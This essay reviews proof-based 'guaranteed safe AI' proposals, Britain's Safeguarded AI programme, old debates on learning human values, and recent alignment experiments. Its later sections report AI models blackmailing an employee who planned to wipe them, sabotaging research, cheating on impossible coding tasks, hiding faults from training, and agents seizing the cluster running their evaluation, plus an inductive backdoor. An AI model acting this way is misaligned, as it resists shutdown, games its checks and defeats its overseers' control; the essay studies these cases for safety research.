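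Another method is to estimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system should then meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step lasts one second and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day but 7% for 30 days.

The same arithmetic led the institute to demand proofs for an AI's rewrites of itself. Proof helps less here because the risk comes from the model that the proof assumes. The true figure may be much better than 7%, since many errors in a model are harmless, but that improvement is not guaranteed. A monitor can reduce the risk if it detects the error in time and the system can stop safely. A self-driving car can usually do this by pulling over, but a hospital can't simply shut off its power supply.

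Critics might say that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world-model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to make the AI safe.

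The second argument is weaker. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, but a verifier has to predict the results of every plan it might approve. The attacker's model could also be another neural network that nobody can audit.

### A DNA synthesis machine

A DNA synthesis machine makes strands of DNA from a given sequence of letters. Dalrymple and colleagues list a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals for this kind of work, and it matters a lot that the goal covers only certain pathogens.

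Engineers could prove that a machine's software refuses any order containing a DNA sequence on a banned list, just as they prove other programs correct. But different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and both GAA and GAG stand for the same building block. A protein with 300 building blocks and two spellings for each would have about 10⁹⁰ spellings, far too many to list.

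A better specification bans the protein. The software translates each order in all six possible ways (three starting points on each of the two strands) and compares the results with a list of banned proteins. One theorem covers all 10⁹⁰ spellings and requires no knowledge of medicine.

A protein slightly different from a listed one may be just as dangerous. The specification could ban everything that shares at least 80% of its building blocks with a listed protein, but this would block some harmless relatives and allow some dangerous ones. No percentage would avoid both errors, because similarity doesn't reliably indicate danger. Somebody could also design an entirely new pathogen that resembled nothing on the list, and the proof would still be valid.

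The real goal is a machine that never makes anything capable of causing an epidemic. To check an order against that requirement, the verifier would need a model of human cells, immune systems and how diseases spread. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about the human body. They would have to infer those facts from data and allow for a margin of error.

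Even with the simple banned list, the guarantee needs a world-model that covers the machine's own chemistry. Suppose each position has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one particular wrong letter, and that errors are independent. If an approved order is two letters away from a banned sequence, about one strand in 100 million will have both wrong letters. A batch of a trillion strands would then contain about 10,000 banned ones, even though the software worked perfectly. If the order is ten letters away, the expected number falls to about 10⁻²⁸. Engineers could therefore restore the guarantee by requiring a safety margin, but a fault that makes errors occur together could break it again.

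A customer might buy harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers and join them later. No theorem about one machine can rule this out. To rule it out, the world-model would have to include the other machines and the people who use them, or the specification would have to reject pieces with many legitimate uses.

Engineers could probably prove a useful theorem about a banned list, and it would stop some attacks. But the specification would miss dangers that don't resemble known threats, and the world-model would not cover the human body or other laboratories.

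### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted much more than a banned list. In their plan, every DNA synthesis machine would run only with a proof of safety, and AI systems that design molecules would have to prove each design safe for humans. Chips would run only certified programs, and drones would need their own proofs to take off. A terrorist would have to get past all of these barriers, so the plan would not depend on any single one.

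To enforce the rules, they proposed "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before a device can carry it out. Sensors would detect tampering with the hardware and erase the cryptographic keys that the device needs to operate. The proposal left some of the most important parts as open problems, including how to prove that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

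Their argument that nothing less than proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his incompleteness theorems. It implies that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation in which the system violates it. A sufficiently powerful AGI might find that situation and exploit it.

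If a computer has a complete description and a finite number of states, and it is safe, then a proof of its safety exists, but people may not be able to find it. The shortest proof about a large program might be too long to write down, so a system could be safe without anyone ever being able to prove it.

The argument is weaker still for the physical world, where no list of axioms is complete. A safe system may lack a proof only because the model leaves out a fact that makes it safe, such as a locked door. Leaving out a fact that makes the system unsafe is more dangerous, because an AGI that cannot break a valid theorem may still find what the model omits, as attackers did with "provably secure" encryption. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

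Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that a system could in theory be safe without an explicit proof, but they worried that people would then have to rely on evidence that a clever adversary could fake. They thought avoiding this would be worth a large part of the world's annual income, then about $105 trillion. This is a good reason to want proofs for the most dangerous equipment, but it does not show that such proofs exist.

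Their title calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI", but in their conclusion they say more cautiously that it may be the only guaranteed solution. The cautious claim is more plausible, if "guaranteed" means guaranteed under stated assumptions. Other methods might still give people a good chance of keeping control, and a 95% chance without a proof would be better than a theorem based on a model that is probably wrong.

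### Dickson's critique and the replies

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of these proposals on the forum LessWrong, arguing that formal verification is unlikely to give strong guarantees against major AI threats any time soon. Omohundro and several other readers replied.

Formal verification needs a complete set of rules to reason from. Dickson pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology have no such set. Omohundro replied that we already know the laws of physics needed for everyday life: the Standard Model, which describes particles and most forces, and general relativity, which describes gravity. Engineers also have formal models of their own fields, and some scientists are translating their models into languages that proof checkers can use.

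This led to a long argument about whether someone who knew only the fundamental laws of physics could predict how water freezes. One reader doubted that they could do so for high pressures, where water forms unusual kinds of ice. Scientists get such results by combining theory with experiments, and they use different approximations for different problems. Another reader thought a computer with unlimited processing power could calculate the freezing point from the known laws alone, but probably agreed that this would not make formal verification workable.

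Both can be right. Goertzel's worry that new physics would overturn a proof seems minor if the known laws cover everything on Earth. But nobody can use those laws directly to calculate what a virus does in a human body, and a proof that uses an approximation needs a reliable limit on the approximation's error. Dickson's objection therefore still holds as a point about what people can calculate.

Dickson argued that even with complete rules, software could not collect accurate enough data about the starting state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded much the same about toxic molecules three months earlier. They proposed inferring what they could not measure and allowing generously for uncertainty. That is reasonable for a power grid with thousands of sensors, but for eight billion human bodies the allowance might have to be so large that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

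Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson was puzzled that supporters of the approach mostly dismissed them. Omohundro agreed that formal methods were not widely used and that this was some evidence of serious difficulties. But Omohundro expected AI to change the situation, and cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well, since AI has greatly reduced the effort of producing proofs. This answers the complaint about effort but not the ones about rules and data.

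Omohundro also stressed that engineers would design new systems to be verifiable. One reader agreed that this could protect a program from attack, but thought it much harder to prove that a program is no threat to anything else. Their example was a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an online database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A proof that rules this out would need a description of every other system the program might affect. The reader expected the same problem to be far worse for synthetic DNA.

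I think the most useful distinction in the discussion is between a proof that outsiders can't misuse a DNA machine's software and a proof that nothing the machine makes can hurt anyone.

Another reader asked whether Omohundro really hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that the aim was to protect infrastructure, including computers, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. The reader thought this useful but incomplete, because a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this might be a huge problem. The final version of the plan would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, so the plan depends on worldwide political agreement as well as theorems. The period before that infrastructure was in place would be the most dangerous.

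### Safeguarded AI in Britain

The largest test of these ideas has been in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, hired David Dalrymple to lead it. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple predicted that people would eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that humans need to flourish. But he accepted that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible. He hoped instead to use general AI to develop specifications and solutions for particular tasks, and then to certify the solutions.

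The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding and originally had three parts. Researchers would develop mathematical languages and software for writing world-models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to train AI to use these tools. Other teams would then test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

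ARIA funded the first and third parts as planned. Its *Funded projects* lists theory teams at universities in Britain and elsewhere, whose work was meant to lead to a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI had singled out in 2020, led one of the projects, which is now closed. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) announced that another £14.2 million was available for software developers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, two of them led by Oxford researchers.

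According to the programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and looked for the most promising uses of the approach. The team is now building and testing tools with companies. This is useful preparation, but it is not yet evidence that a gatekeeper can guarantee the safety of a real supply chain.

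In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million plan to train a specialised AI and redirected the money to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial AI would soon acquire most of the skills the programme needed, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

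ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy, and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a chatbot. That plan assumed developers might keep the riskiest AI from the public, an assumption ARIA considered "falsified" by the pace of progress.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start and co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took over as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as a normal result of its policy of appointing directors for fixed terms. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, and countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate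 only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams use AI to help prove that important software is secure. They work in eight-week sprints, which *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes as a way to keep adjusting their ambitions. A separate team attacks each system they verify. An earlier American programme is a good precedent. Its verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

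In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The broader area's other programme, described in ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and cooperate securely. ARIA wrote in a note on the page for Dalrymple's 2023 document that the original beliefs "still hold", that the remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected. The move therefore looks like a reorganisation made after the important changes had already happened.

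ARIA's reasons were about speed and politics, much like the institute's, and it did not say that it had found specifications or world-models too hard to write. But the programme has moved towards problems where both are easier. The requirement that nobody can log in without a password is simple to state, and the relevant world is mostly other software. A clinical trial, by contrast, involves human bodies, and an energy network involves weather, markets and millions of customers. The move is only mild support for the critics, because Ammann still plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

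Ammann also expects specifications and assumptions to matter more once AI can write and check proofs, because people will then have to put most of their effort into deciding whether the theorem is the right one. The programme therefore funds research on how to help people find hidden assumptions, and on how those affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. The institute had warned in 2013 that a specification could miss something people care about.

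The ambition has also attracted new people, including the founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit. Some of the founders are researchers from cryptography. The founders hope to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy, by turning vague aims into exact definitions and working out what is achievable under stated assumptions. They expect to publish impossibility results as well as guarantees. Either could eventually settle some of the critics' objections, which years of slow progress cannot do.

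### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple's opinions have shifted more than the programme's stated aims. In January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the *Guardian* that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

He has also become much more hopeful about the AI systems themselves. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he wrote that recent language models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, and that alignment is "much much easier" than he had thought. He told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that he had held a similar view in about 2012. He gave it up after AlphaGo's victory, which suggested that a machine could become very good at strategy without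 gaining wisdom. Language models changed his mind again because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He now expects self-improving AI to become morally better too, although he still sees a risk of 5–8% and considers that unacceptable.

These opinions are compatible, because a system could have good values and still make serious mistakes. ARIA has not cited his optimism as a reason for changing the programme, and nothing he said in either exchange implies that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But if he is right about the models' values, there is less need for a gatekeeper that works even when the AI is hostile.

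Dalrymple's evidence is hard for others to assess. He said his confidence returned largely through talking to language models, and admitted that he would have found this very suspicious in 2024. Alfour objected that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question, and that long conversations with them can distort people's judgement. Dalrymple agreed that the models of 2026 still often try to deceive their users. He blamed this partly on the hostile instructions that companies give the models, but a gatekeeper would have to deal with the deception whatever its cause.

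## Whether building and testing worked as the critics expected

Some critics who thought proof infeasible expected people to learn how to make AI safe by building early systems instead, studying how they behaved and correcting their mistakes. AI companies have since done something like this. Their models usually behave well, but good behaviour learned in one situation doesn't always carry over to another, and nobody has a theory that reliably predicts when it will.

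### Goertzel's four steps

Goertzel described his plan in the 2010 post that IEET also published:

1. Build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study them by experiment, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Combine the results with conceptual work to reach a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
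4. Decide together, as humanity, what to do next. People might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep AI and other technologies from going wrong.

Goertzel thought most AI researchers implicitly agreed with something like this plan to build early systems and learn by experimenting on them. The institute's supporters could not agree, because the plan depends on early systems being safe to experiment on. If a hard takeoff could start from an AI with a toddler's abilities, the experiment might kill everyone before anyone could learn from it. Goertzel thought a takeoff was very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGIs.

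Events so far have supported Goertzel on this point. Companies have released many generations of increasingly general models, and researchers have had years to experiment on them.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001 Hibbard had proposed a more specific way to give machines good values. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned ability into more powerful machines as their source of reward. Those machines would learn by reinforcement, trying different actions and repeating the ones that earned rewards. By 2004 Hibbard thought it safer to let a machine keep updating its idea of happiness, rewarding it when people agreed with its judgements.

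Yudkowsky criticised the 2001 version in a draft book chapter, and he and Hibbard argued about it on several mailing lists in June 2006. In the chapter, Yudkowsky raised the worry about tiny smiley faces and compared it to the parable of the army's tank network. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would not be so easily fooled. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks, and that the mistake would look foolish only to people who already knew what the programmers wanted.

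Hibbard asked whether this was supposed to be a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. Yudkowsky answered that it was a failure of friendliness, and gave the example of an AI that learns from 15 labelled pictures. Three show human smiles, which are labelled good, and the rest show dogs, cats, boats and a car, which aren't. Later the AI encounters molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits all 15 labels, but so does a rule that also counts smiley faces. The AI can easily tell a smiley face from a person, but the labels don't settle whether the difference matters. A cleverer AI would have the same problem, because the missing information is about what its programmers want.

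Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version had the same flaw, because a machine that sought people's agreement might be satisfied by tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He also pointed out that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody gets a chance to teach it that this would be wrong. Once it can, the vast number of smiles would far outweigh its makers' frowns.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the proposal, in which the machine recognised emotions as accurately as any human, gave extra weight to unhappiness, and gained nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky replied that saying "accurately" skipped the hard part, which was getting the machine to classify things the way people do. Hibbard had a point, because Yudkowsky had not shown that every system trained this way must fail. But the example does show that a system can score perfectly on the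 training pictures and still have a terrible goal.

### What people built instead

None of the critics' own designs led to the general AI systems that people now use. OpenCog started in 2008 with code from Goertzel's company, Novamente, and money from both Novamente and the institute. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel described a design that combined his own system for reasoning with logic and probability with several other AI methods. By then the institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. OpenCog has not produced an AGI, and general ability came instead from large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text.

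This counts against the critics' designs more than against their method. Developers learned what large networks could do mostly by training them and observing the results, as Legg's 2006 paper would suggest.

Training on text also supplied much of the information missing from Yudkowsky's example. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Models trained on a large share of what people have written now understand those values "fairly innately", as the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso put it in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). A language model shown the 15 pictures has already learned that people care about smiles because of the people smiling, though it won't necessarily act on that knowledge.

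Developers then train the model to behave well, using examples of good answers, feedback and written principles. Anthropic calls the principles for its Claude models a constitution. One widely used form of feedback closely resembles Hibbard's 2004 proposal. A preference model learns which answers people like, and the language model learns to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Goertzel had expected an AGI to learn human values mainly by interacting with people. Feedback is a kind of interaction, but much of what language models have learned about human values came from text.

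### When good behaviour carries over

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent reads a company's emails and finds that an employee plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blamed this mostly on a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the test the model had tools and acted on its own. They think it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

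They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
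| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on advice gave the most interesting result, because the advice looked very little like the test. In training, the model only talked to people about their problems, yet it behaved better when it had tools and a dilemma of its own. It also did best on a broader set of checks. By contrast, training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this second kind of training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, so the blackmail test alone would have made the problem look solved. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

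Claude produced the advice by rewriting each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. They also found that the preference model was poor at selecting examples to use, probably because it had not learned what good behaviour looked like in such dilemmas. This is a mild case of the weakness Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's plan, since the preference model was unreliable outside the situations it had learned from.

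In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran an experiment close to Yudkowsky's example. They first trained two identical models on different documents about the same cheese preferences, one set explaining them by pro-American values and the other by affordability. They then gave both models the same training on which cheeses to prefer. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, the first model then leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible art and fashion.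 Since the cheese training was identical, the difference came from the earlier documents. Yudkowsky was right that examples alone do not settle what a system learns from them, but the experiment also shows that developers can supply some of the missing information in plain language.

OpenAI researchers have found similar effects using rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared two models given the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual material with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed for other purposes, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests,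 and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the new conversations were all about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%, a large improvement but still far from good. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant benefit on the ten tests they compared, so the gains seem to have depended on what was rewarded. The model trained on the full set of traits also refused more ordinary requests, 2.7% instead of 1.5%. On tests drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, its average gain was only about 4 points.

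Both companies were testing their own methods, and they measured how often models misbehaved only in situations that somebody had thought to test. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million dilemmas. The results have not settled the question even within Anthropic. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they had to try many kinds of training to find one that generalized so well.

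Training can also generalize in unwanted ways. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the murderous goals of the bad Terminator, although none of its training examples had rewarded them. It apparently inferred which character it was supposed to be, then drew on what it had learned about the films to play that character. Broad training data therefore helps a model infer what its trainers meant, but it also makes more wrong inferences possible.

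### The missing theory

Goertzel's third step was to turn such results into a solid theory before anyone decided whether to build a superhuman AI. Researchers have some useful rules of thumb, such as explaining the reasons for good behaviour and using varied examples. But Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content.

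One idea that might grow into a theory is that good behaviour depends on a few broad traits, so that strengthening one improves many kinds of behaviour at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the scores of many OpenAI models on different alignment tests. If a single trait strongly influenced all the scores, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. The average correlation was only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was more than chance would explain, but it leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained.

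Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), another early attempt, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Sixteen years after Goertzel's post, the paper notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

Two groups that had aimed for a deep understanding of neural networks have adopted less ambitious goals. In 2025 Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was the need to investigate cases in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Goertzel hoped that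 early systems would provide the evidence for a theory. They have provided plenty, but they also create urgent problems that take up time researchers could spend on the theory.

People can make a technology work before they have a theory of it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before they understood them, and that studying the engines led to the science of thermodynamics. A theory of neural networks may arrive in the same way. But Goertzel's plan put the theory first because a superhuman AI could do much more damage than a boiler explosion, which kills only the people nearby.

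That order no longer holds in mathematics, where AI can outdo human experts, as it did with VP ≠ VNP. Humanity also hasn't made the joint decision that Goertzel's fourth step called for. A pause was one of his options, and the institute now campaigns for one. But Goertzel wrote in the same post that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so he can hardly have expected people to choose a pause.

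### From weaker systems to stronger ones

The institute's supporters can accept all the good results and still doubt that they apply to a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky argued that some of a system's faults cannot appear while it is weak. In 2013 he also compared a superintelligent system to an item from a barrel nobody had sampled.

Claude 4 is a small example of the problem. Anthropic's conversation-based training had worked well enough for chatbots but was no longer enough once the models could use tools. There is also some evidence that greater ability can make training riskier. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, said that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable to this.

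Several people who work on current models share the institute's worry. Evan Hubinger, who once worked at the institute and now leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that future ones were still very worrying. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer in March 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet.

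Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic and left a job in AI safety in December 2025, seeing no point in more speculative alignment research. Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take over. New models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, developers never have to jump from a weak system to a superintelligent one, and they can use models they already trust to help monitor the next generation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, said that basic versions of this had worked better than expected, but that a lot would start to fail once models were far beyond humans.

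Anthropic's response to blackmail by Claude 4 is a good example of what the optimists have in mind. Anthropic found the problem in tests, worked out a likely cause and changed how it trained its models, and Claude Opus 4.5 no longer blackmailed anyone in the same tests. But this worked because the fault was easy to see and the blackmail was fictional.

Faults may become harder to see. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that models are getting better at noticing when a situation is artificial. But OpenAI found that models that scored better on one of its tests also tended to behave better in real use, so tests remain informative. Lindsey worries that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves people less to check.

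Training a model to correct a fault can also teach it to hide the fault. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and tests reveal 90 of them. If further training removes 80 of those and teaches the model to conceal the other 10, the model will pass the tests with 20 bad habits remaining. The next generation of models may then start with those 20 habits and be more capable of acting on them.

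Gradual progress helps only if people notice the warnings and have time to respond. In Christiano's main example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over anything larger, and people learned about the failure while it was still fairly harmless, much as the optimists would predict. Christiano thinks the incident otherwise followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, which would leave much less time to learn from each failure before the next generation arrives.
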